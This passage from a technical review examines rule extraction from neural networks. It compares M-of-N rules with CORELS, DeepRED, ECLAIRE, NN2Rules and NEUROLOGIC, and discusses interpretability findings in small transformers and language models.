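| Thesis | 1-of-1 | 0 | 33% |

The workshop paper prints the errors for its filter as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but these are almost certainly fractions with a percent sign added by mistake. The thesis gives the error of its 3-of-6 rule as 0.061, which it equates with 93.9% accuracy. It also used only 1,000 examples, so the smallest possible nonzero error was 0.1%.

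With the corrected errors, the 5-of-13 rule has the lowest $L$ of the three when $\beta$ is below about 0.05, the 3-of-4 rule when $\beta$ is between about 0.05 and 0.63, and the single literal when $\beta$ is higher. The 3-of-4 rule seems like a good compromise, since it drops nine of the 13 literals and adds less than two percentage points of error.

The logarithm makes long rules look less complex than they are. The DNF of the 5-of-13 rule is 536 times as long as that of the 3-of-4 rule, but its complexity is only 3.5 times as high. An "and" of 13 literals has the same complexity as the 3-of-4 rule, 0.14, although most readers would find it longer.

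This example also supports the objection about meaning, because the 5-of-13 rule accurately describes a unit that by itself carries almost no information about the picture. The unit is the most informative one for its filter, but splitting its activations at the cut-off gives only 0.015 bits of information about the network's answer. Ten equally common kinds of clothing have an entropy of 3.3 bits, so knowing whether the unit is on removes about half a percent of the uncertainty.

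### Comparison with an optimal search

If the program finds no good rule, there may be none, or the search may have missed it. Odense and d'Avila Garcez therefore compared it with CORELS, an algorithm by Angelino and colleagues that produces rule lists ("if this, answer yes; otherwise, if that, answer no") and can prove that its list is the best possible for the chosen settings. They used small networks trained to rate used cars, to predict where a protein sits in an *E. coli* bacterium, and to recognise promoters. These are their results at roughly similar complexities, with fidelity measured for single hidden units:

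| Hidden layer | CORELS complexity | CORELS fidelity | M-of-N complexity | M-of-N fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, first | 0.124 | 93.4% | 0.131 | 90.3% |
| Cars, first | 0.040 | 87.3% | 0.031 | 85.4% |
| Cars, second | 0.053 | 99.05% | 0.057 | 98.4% |
| Cars, second | 0.079 | 99.42% | 0.069 | 98.6% |
| *E. coli* | 0.165 | 91.6% | 0.189 | 90.2% |

In three of the five rows, the CORELS rules are both simpler and more accurate than the M-of-N rules, and in the fourth row the M-of-N rules make more than twice as many errors. Odense and d'Avila Garcez call the M-of-N rules only marginally worse, which seems generous. But the M-of-N search is much more practical. One of the CORELS searches on the car network took half an hour, compared with a second for the M-of-N search. On the promoter network, CORELS ran out of memory, while the M-of-N search finished in 700 seconds with 89% fidelity.

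A short, accurate rule proves that the unit has a simple description. If the M-of-N search finds no such rule, the unit may still have a simple description that the search missed because of the ranking, the restriction to M-of-N rules, or the limit of one cut-off per unit.

### Four layers in three networks

The main experiment used three networks trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. All three have two convolutional layers, with 16 and 8 filters, followed by a layer of 128 units that output their weighted sums without an activation function. The final layer has one unit for each digit and applies softmax, which turns the ten weighted sums into probabilities. One network uses ReLU in its convolutional layers and another uses tanh. In the third, the first three layers were trained as an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input without labels, and only the softmax layer was trained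 to classify digits.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez extracted rules from every layer at many values of $\beta$ and measured their errors on 5,000 test images.

The most accurate rules for each layer were about as accurate for the ReLU network as for the tanh network, but the tanh network's rules could be made much shorter before their errors rose. This was true even in the 128-unit layer, which is linear in both networks. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that the cause is saturation. Once a tanh unit is close to 1 or −1, further input hardly changes it, so fewer of its inputs may have only a small effect.

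The 128-unit layer was the hardest to describe in both networks, and no rule in the search was accurate enough, whatever its length. Its units have many inputs that are each too weak to include in a rule but together have a large effect on the sum. Towell and Shavlik had the same problem with low-weight links in much smaller networks.

Overall, the autoencoder's hidden layers were easier to describe with M-of-N rules. The rules for its 128-unit layer were more accurate than those for the same layer in the other networks, and their error rose significantly only when complexity fell below 0.08. In the second layer, the autoencoder's rules of moderate length were more accurate than the tanh network's, with 6.1% error at a complexity of 0.144 compared with 6.6% at 0.18. For very short rules, with complexities of about 0.05, the tanh network had the lower error, at 8.4% compared with 9.6% for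 the autoencoder.

Apart from the final layer, Odense found no clear relationship between a layer's depth and how well short rules described it. These results don't support the idea that later layers are always easier to describe because they hold more abstract concepts.

### The final layer

Rules for the softmax units of the ReLU and tanh networks were both short and accurate. At an average complexity of 0.087, Odense and d'Avila Garcez report an average error of "0.013%", which is probably another fraction, since their table gives 98.7% fidelity for MNIST with similar rules. They then repeated the experiment on Fashion-MNIST and on the Olivetti faces, a set of photographs of 40 people:

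| Dataset | Inputs to each output unit | Complexity ($\beta = 0$) | Fidelity ($\beta = 0$) | Complexity ($\beta = 0.1$) | Fidelity ($\beta = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivetti faces | 256 | 0.03 | 100% | 0.024 | 99.9% |
| MNIST | 128 | 0.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,024 | 0.28 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 98.8% |

In three small networks that Odense added in the thesis, final-layer rules also kept between 96.4% and 99.7% fidelity with $\beta = 0.1$.

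The MNIST row shows that a small penalty can make rules much shorter. A rule with a complexity of 0.7 uses more than 80 of the 128 units, while one with a complexity of 0.06 can be as short as 4-of-8. This simplification lowers fidelity by less than one percentage point.

Complexities from different networks aren't comparable because the formula divides by a maximum that depends on the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, even the shortest rule with a complexity of 0.06 contains about 60 literals. Odense remarks that a dozen literals are often enough in the final layer. That fits the results for digits and faces, but not those for clothing, unless the complexities in that row were calculated differently.

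A useful baseline for the fidelity figures is a rule that never fires. If each rule decides whether the network chooses one particular class, this baseline agrees with the network on about 90% of digits and 97.5% of faces. The extracted rules remove nearly nine-tenths of the baseline's errors on digits and almost all of its errors on faces.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez contradict themselves about the autoencoder. In their abstract, they describe the softmax layer as "highly explainable" in both convolutional networks and autoencoders. In the body, they report that no rule of any complexity was accurate for the softmax layer on top of the autoencoder. The second statement is probably correct, because Odense repeats it in the thesis and builds a further experiment on it.

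### What the literals mean

A rule for one of the faces shows what a successful extraction leaves unexplained. The network identifies person 32 exactly when this rule holds:

- 3 of {$h_{71}$, $h_{154}$, not $h_{228}$, not $h_{238}$, not $h_{246}$}

The rule has 100% fidelity on the dataset and uses only five of 256 hidden units. It shows how the network combines evidence from these units, but a reader can't tell what that evidence is without knowing what units such as $h_{71}$ respond to.

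Odense tried to fill this gap with pictures. One method, LIME, explains individual answers by hiding parts of the image and measuring how the output changes. It linked $h_{154}$ to the jaw and the area around the eyes, but highlighted different regions in different photographs. It also marked the area above the right eye as important for the network's answer, but not for any of the three literals Odense examined with it. A second method generated images that activate each unit as strongly as possible. These looked like blurred faces, and every literal in the rule depended on several regions, including the shoulders. None of the five units corresponded to anything as simple as "high cheekbones". The objection about distributed representations therefore seems right about what these units mean, but it doesn't follow that no short rule can exist.

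Single units may also not be the natural things to name in this layer's rules. The layer below the softmax is linear, so one could replace its units with linear combinations of those units and adjust the softmax weights to compensate. The network would produce exactly the same outputs, but the extracted rules would be different.

Odense tried a change of this kind using principal component analysis, which replaces the units with uncorrelated combinations of them that capture as much of the variation in their activations as possible. With these combinations as literals, the autoencoder's final layer became much easier to describe, while the final layers of the other networks became as hard to describe as the autoencoder's had been. The other layers hardly changed. Odense calls the result intriguing but inconclusive. It suggests that training on the correct answers aligned the useful information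 with single units, while the autoencoder spread it over combinations of units. A bad result for single units can therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong literals.

Recent work on language models also suggests that this choice matters. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. When they held all but about 200 of the neurons in one type of layer at their average activations, the model's preference for the right verb form hardly changed. They measured these neurons immediately after the activation function. When they measured the same layers one step later, after a set of weights had mixed the neurons together, they needed about 100 times as many components. Their explanation is that an activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the network's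 features more likely to line up with single neurons.

These results are a reason to keep studying individual neurons. But a list of 200 neurons isn't a rule, and Arora and colleagues didn't test whether M-of-N rules describe when those neurons are active.

### Rules on adversarial images

Odense and d'Avila Garcez also replaced the final layer of the MNIST network with its extracted rules and tested the combination on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. They made 1,000 such images with a standard method that shifts every pixel a little in the direction that most increases the network's error. The original network misclassified all of them, while the version with the most complex rules classified 376 correctly.

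The simplest rules did worst against attacks, misclassifying 80.8% of the images compared with 62.4% for the most complex. On the faces, the most complex rules misclassified 87.5% of the images made by the same method and 82% of those made by another. The researchers had hoped that short rules would resist attacks better, because a network can be fooled when many individually unimportant units all move slightly in the wrong direction, and a short rule ignores most of those units.

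The attacks targeted the original final layer, so almost any change to that layer might have corrected the classification of some of the images. A proper test of robustness would use images designed to fool the rules.

The rules disagreed with the network on all 376 images they classified correctly, so their fidelity on the adversarial images was at most 62.4%. On ordinary test images, each rule had agreed with its output unit more than 98% of the time.

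### Errors that pass from layer to layer

In the layer experiments, Odense and d'Avila Garcez gave every rule the network's true activations as inputs, so errors in the first layer's rules could not affect the second layer's. This is the right way to compare layers, but it doesn't show whether the rules for all four layers would work together.

The rules for different layers couldn't be joined because the cut-offs for a unit's inputs were chosen separately for each unit. For example, one rule might predict whether a hidden unit's activation is at least 0.5, while a rule in the next layer depends on whether it is at least 0.7. If the activation is 0.6, the first condition is true and the second is false. Odense proposes choosing one cut-off per unit, starting with the last hidden layer and working down. The cut-offs in the last hidden layer are chosen according to how much information each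 unit gives about the network's answer, and those in the layer below according to how much information each unit gives about the literals above it.

Odense didn't build such a hierarchy, reasoning that it could be no better than its least accurate layer. That is plausible but not certain, because an M-of-N rule can be right even when some of its literals are wrong. For example, a 3-of-5 rule might have literals that come from rules in the layer below, each wrong 6% of the time independently of the others. At least one literal will be wrong in 27% of cases. If all five should be true, the rule gives the wrong answer only when three or more literals are wrong, about 0.2% of the time. If exactly three should be true, it gives the wrong answer about 15% of the time. The effect of errors in the lower layer therefore depends on how often the number of true literals is close to M.

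How much the errors in a layer's rules matter depends partly on which units the next layer uses. The short final-layer rules for MNIST may need only about eight of the 128 units below them, and the average error over all 128 doesn't measure how well rules describe those eight.

Thrun had warned that approximate rules would accumulate errors in deep networks, and avoided the problem by proving rules about the network as a whole. However, for a network with only five hidden units, which modelled the movements of a robot arm, Thrun's method needed 10,000 rules to cover 84.4% of the arm's possible positions.

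## Rules over binarised hidden units in later deep networks

Most later decompositional methods still used cut-offs to reduce hidden units to true or false, but described the units with decision trees or DNF formulas instead of M-of-N rules. In 2023, El Mekkaoui and colleagues, citing an earlier review by He, Ma and Wang, reported that most extraction methods were built for networks with at most three hidden layers. Researchers have since extracted rules from a six-layer language model, although they described one layer at a time.

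### Substituting one layer's rules into the next

DeepRED, which Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen introduced in 2016, extends an older single-hidden-layer method called CRED to deeper networks. It fits a decision tree that predicts the network's output from the activations of the last hidden layer. For each test in that tree, such as "$h_3$ is above 0.6", it fits another tree that predicts whether the test is true from the layer below, and it repeats this down to the inputs. DeepRED then replaces each condition on a hidden unit with the rules that predict it, until only conditions on the inputs remain.

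The lower trees in this procedure predict exactly the conditions that the upper trees use, which avoids the mismatched cut-offs that kept Odense from joining the rules for different layers. Substituting the rules takes the most computation, because their number can multiply at each layer. If a rule has three conditions on hidden units and ten lower-level rules lead to each condition, substitution gives up to 1,000 rules. Decision trees also need very many nodes to represent counting rules such as 5-of-13.

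According to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, the running time of DeepRED and its successor REM-D grows exponentially with the depth of the network and the size of the training set. ECLAIRE, which Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik published in 2021, was designed to overcome this. It learns rules that predict the network's output from each hidden layer, then rewrites their conditions directly in terms of the inputs, without substituting through the layers in between.

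### Exact rules for small networks

Both methods fit their trees or rules to data, so the result only approximates the network. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) instead derives rules from the network's weights, and these rules give the same answer as the network on every possible input.

NN2Rules works for ReLU units, which have no natural "on" level. Suppose a ReLU unit adds up three binary inputs and subtracts 1. It is on when 2-of-{$x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$} holds, but its output is 1 if two inputs are on and 2 if all three are, and the next layer may respond differently to the two values. NN2Rules therefore stores a formula with each condition. Here the formula would be $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 1$ when the unit is on and 0 otherwise. For the next layer, NN2Rules combines the conditions of the incoming units, adds up their formulas, and works out when the new sum is positive. At the output, only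 the sign of the sum matters, so it drops the formulas and leaves plain "and" rules.

The guarantee comes with restrictions. Every input feature must be categorical, so numbers such as age have to be cut into ranges first, and the network must choose between two classes. If the hidden units are sigmoid instead of ReLU, the method has to treat them as simply on or off, which is again an approximation. Lal and Mithal's test networks had two hidden layers, with six units and three units. The rules below are for the positive class, and the short list keeps only those that match at least one training example:

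| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules in full list | Rules in short list | Fidelity of short list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% |
| Nursery admissions | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% |

12,802 rules are too many for a person to read to understand nine hidden units. The network has so few possible inputs that running it on all of them and recording the outputs would also give an exact description. The list is long partly because the method always tests features in the same order, which Lal and Mithal acknowledge splits single rules into several narrower ones.

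The full list reproduces all of the network's mistakes. On the cars data, the short list reproduced 53.8% of them and Lal and Mithal's version of TREPAN reproduced 38.5%. These percentages match 7 and 5 out of 13 mistakes, so they are rough. Their version of TREPAN also used only the training examples and didn't generate extra inputs.

Some researchers have gone back to training networks that are easier to turn into rules. The rules in *Bern2Edge* describe a small student network trained to imitate the original. The student's activation functions are learned curves, and the method divides each unit's weighted sum into ranges at the curve's turning points. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, build networks entirely from "and" and "or" units. One network recovered the rules of tic-tac-toe by learning to predict whether X had won.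 A 2-of-3 rule takes four units in such a network, three "and" units for the pairs and one "or" unit to join them. MofN's promoter rules were about as accurate as the KBANN networks they came from, so Perreault and colleagues' claim that the knowledge put into KBANN networks could not be extracted again after training is too strong.

### Listing on-off patterns

*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) picks one layer and looks for units that separate one class from the rest, instead of using layer-by-layer substitution. For each unit and class, it chooses the cut-off $t$ with the highest "purity", which is the share of the class's examples with activations of at least $t$, plus the share of all other examples with activations below $t$. A useless unit scores about 1 and a perfect one scores 2. The method keeps the few units with the highest purity for each class and treats "the activation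 is at least $t$" as a literal.

It then runs the class's examples through the network and records which literals are true for each. Every distinct pattern becomes one clause of a DNF formula. Geng and colleagues give an example with four literals and five inputs, which produce three distinct patterns: 1111, 1110 and 1101. The formula is

($p_1$ and $p_2$ and $p_3$ and $p_4$) or ($p_1$ and $p_2$ and $p_3$ and not $p_4$) or ($p_1$ and $p_2$ and not $p_3$ and $p_4$).

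This rule has twelve literals, but $p_1$ and $p_2$ are always true and at least one of $p_3$ and $p_4$ is too, so it can be shortened to "$p_1$ and $p_2$ and 1-of-{$p_3$, $p_4$}", which has four literals and accepts exactly the same patterns. The single counting rule 3-of-{$p_1$, $p_2$, $p_3$, $p_4$} is simpler, but it also accepts 1011 and 0111, which none of the five inputs produced.

Fifteen literals have 32,768 possible patterns, so a list made from a few thousand examples can't include them all. The rule 12-of-15 would cover 576 patterns, including some that never appeared in the examples. Accepting these unseen patterns is correct if they are merely rare members of the class, but a mistake if they belong to another class. Geng and colleagues start from the idea behind such a rule, that an input is more likely to belong to the class when more of the literals are true. They then list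 patterns and use a decision tree to reduce the list to a shorter set of clauses, without trying an M-of-N rule.

They compared NEUROLOGIC with ECLAIRE and with CGXPLAIN, a 2023 method, on small networks for four tasks. One is an artificial exclusive-or problem, two use breast cancer data and one, MAGIC, is about detecting gamma rays:

| Task | ECLAIRE fidelity | ECLAIRE clauses | CGXPLAIN fidelity | CGXPLAIN clauses | NEUROLOGIC fidelity | NEUROLOGIC clauses |
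|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 91.4% | 87.0 | 92.4% | 3.6 | 90.3% | 10.8 |
| Oestrogen receptor status | 94.7% | 48.3 | 94.7% | 5.9 | 92.7% | 5.8 |
| Tumour type | 89.4% | 30.0 | 89.1% | 5.2 | 92.0% | 3.6 |
| MAGIC | 87.4% | 392.2 | 91.5% | 7.4 | 90.8% | 6.0 |

NEUROLOGIC was the fastest of the three on every task, taking 17 seconds on MAGIC compared with 240 for ECLAIRE, but it had the highest fidelity on only one task.

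Geng and colleagues report that NEUROLOGIC's clauses are shorter than ECLAIRE's, averaging 3.6 conditions on MAGIC compared with 1,513. The larger figure is almost certainly ECLAIRE's total number of conditions, because MAGIC has only ten features and dividing 1,513 by ECLAIRE's 392 clauses gives 3.9 each. If CGXPLAIN's figures are totals too, its clauses are shorter than NEUROLOGIC's on MAGIC and exclusive-or, about the same length on receptor status, and longer only on tumour type.

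### Rules for a six-layer language model

The more ambitious test used DistilBERT, a language model with six layers and about 66 million parameters. Geng and colleagues took a version trained to label Twitter posts as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad, and extracted a separate set of rules from each layer. They started with 15 literals per class, but the final clauses kept only about four to six of them:

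| Layer | Accuracy of the rules |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38.9% |
| 2 | 43.7% |
| 3 | 62.8% |
| 4 | 66.9% |
| 5 | 78.9% |
| 6 | 80.58% |

The model's own accuracy is 80.59%, so 114 short clauses over the last layer classify posts as well as the model does. The clauses rarely contain negated literals, which would suit a counting rule but doesn't show that one would fit.

Equal accuracy doesn't show that the rules describe the model. Two classifiers that each label 80.6% of posts correctly could disagree on up to 39% of them, and Geng and colleagues give no fidelity figure for DistilBERT. The method also appears to choose its cut-offs using the correct labels rather than the model's predictions. If so, the rules are a new classifier trained on the model's activations, and their accuracy mainly shows that a post's label is easy to predict from the last layer. The "units" are individual numbers in a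 layer's output, not threshold units, so there is no single weighted sum from which to read a rule.

To find out what the literals mean, Geng and colleagues hid one word of a post at a time and checked whether any literal in the rule changed. In the first two layers, the words that mattered for sadness were mostly words like "the", "I" and "of". By the sixth layer, they were "sad", "lost", "depression" and "nightmare". The word lists make the rules readable but lose much of the accuracy. When used to detect sad posts, the words had an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for a standard emotion dictionary. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1.

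### A 1-of-34 rule in a satisfiability solver

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, found a rule of the M-of-N type in the weights of a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models. They trained it to decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause true. Each formula had ten clauses of two literals and up to five variables, so it had at most 32 possible assignments. The network was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

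Its second and final block has 512 hidden ReLU units, but only 34 have a noticeable effect on the answer. All 34 push towards "satisfiable", with weights above 2.9. The rest of the block pushes the other way, by less than 6 on every formula tested. The network therefore outputs "satisfiable" if at least 1 of the 34 units has an activation a little above 2.

The hidden units also have meanings. Each responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. For example, one is active when a formula is satisfied by making only the first variable true, or by either of two similar assignments. So the network solves the problem by brute force, dividing the 32 assignments among its units.

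Palumbo and colleagues wrote two versions of this interpretation. The simpler one describes each unit as an "or" of one to three assignments, which is again a 1-of-N rule. The other uses small decision trees, which can also require that an assignment does *not* satisfy the formula, because some assignments lower a unit's activation.

### Replacing parts of the network

Palumbo and colleagues required an interpretation to pass two kinds of test. It must predict what happens inside the network, and the network must still give the same answers when the interpretation replaces one of its parts. They ran both kinds on each part separately and on everything up to that part, where early mistakes could affect later steps.

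Replacing a part requires translating in both directions. To read the hidden layer, they counted a unit as on if its activation was above 0.5. To put the rules' predictions back into the network, they set each "on" unit to 2 and each "off" unit to 0. The figures below are upper limits, with 95% confidence, on how often each failure occurs:

| Failure | "Or" rules | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| The rules get at least one of the 34 units wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
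| The network's answer changes when the rules replace the hidden layer | 0.29% | 1.28% |
| The same, but without raising "on" units to 2 | 13.5% | 24.9% |

One cut-off wasn't enough because the network adds up graded activations. A unit at 0.5 with a weight of 2.9 contributes only 1.45, far short of the threshold of 6. Real units often stay below 2, but several respond to the same assignment, and their combined contributions reach the threshold. If the rules correctly predict that one unit is on but give it an activation of only 0.5, the network may output "unsatisfiable". Conversely, using 2 as the cut-off for reading activations would miss satisfiable formulas for which several units are moderately active but none reaches 2.

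With a cut-off of 0.5, the rule "at least one of the 34 units is on" still matches the network's answer on more than 99.5% of the formulas tested. This agreement may not hold for other formulas, since the weights alone guarantee only that one unit above about 2 is sufficient.

The 0.29% figure for the "or" rules is weak evidence of how the network works. Together, the published rules cover all 32 assignments, so they are a correct test of satisfiability and should disagree with the network only when the network is wrong, which happens on 0.24% of test formulas. Any other correct solver would match the network's answers equally well, however it worked. Evidence that the network tries out assignments has to come from its weights and from the tests on its hidden units, where the "or" rules do worse than the trees.

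The results also bear on whether rules for several layers can work together. Odense expected a hierarchy of rules to be no better than its least accurate layer. Here the descriptions of the hidden layer fail on 18% or 31% of formulas, yet the final answer changes on about 1% or less. Many errors don't change the result of an "or", because it is still true if another unit is correctly on. When Palumbo and colleagues replaced 1% of the clauses with random ones, about 9.5% of formulas contained an error after the first step, but with the decision trees the final disagreement rose only from 1.3% to 3.2%.

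This is a strong example of a readable hidden layer in a favourable setting. A formula with 30 variables has more than a billion assignments, so no network could have a separate unit for each one. The rule is only an "or", which DNF can express equally well.

### Counting in language models

In language models, some research on groups of neurons comes close to M-of-N rules. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) examines layer 11 of one model and counts a neuron as on when its activation exceeds 0.1. Seven neurons are on for 74% to 99% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the layer processes almost linearly, but only 15% to 26% of those it processes in a highly nonlinear way. An eighth neuron, N2123, is rarely on at the same time as any of the seven. The paper treats the seven as a "consensus" and relates how far they agree to whether N2123 fires. Turning this into an M-of-N rule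 would require choosing how many of the seven must be off and measuring how often that correctly predicts that N2123 fires.

The pattern held at five different cut-offs and was absent from an untrained model. N2123 and the others are seldom on together, but this is weak evidence by itself. A neuron that fires on 5% of tokens can't overlap with any other neuron on more than 5%. In 220 of 1,000 trials, random neurons with similar firing rates overlapped even less than the real group. The link between the level of agreement and N2123 was specific to the real neurons.

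*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that six of the seven neurons respond to the structure of the text. One, for instance, fires on words such as "and" and "but" in the middle of a clause. The seventh fires on concrete references such as dates, names and amounts of money, and its effect on the layer's output is nearly unrelated to that of the other six. A count over all seven would treat it as interchangeable with the rest, so a rule that lists it separately, such as "the seventh and M of the other six", might fit better.

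Counting also appears in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), which describes features that a second network has learned from a language model's activations. Under most of its rules, a feature becomes active, or stays inactive, when a certain word came earlier in the text. In a few counting rules, a feature becomes active only once a word has occurred more than a certain number of times. If each literal is "the word is at position $i$", a counting rule is an M-of-N rule over positions, and a reader can check its literals in the text.
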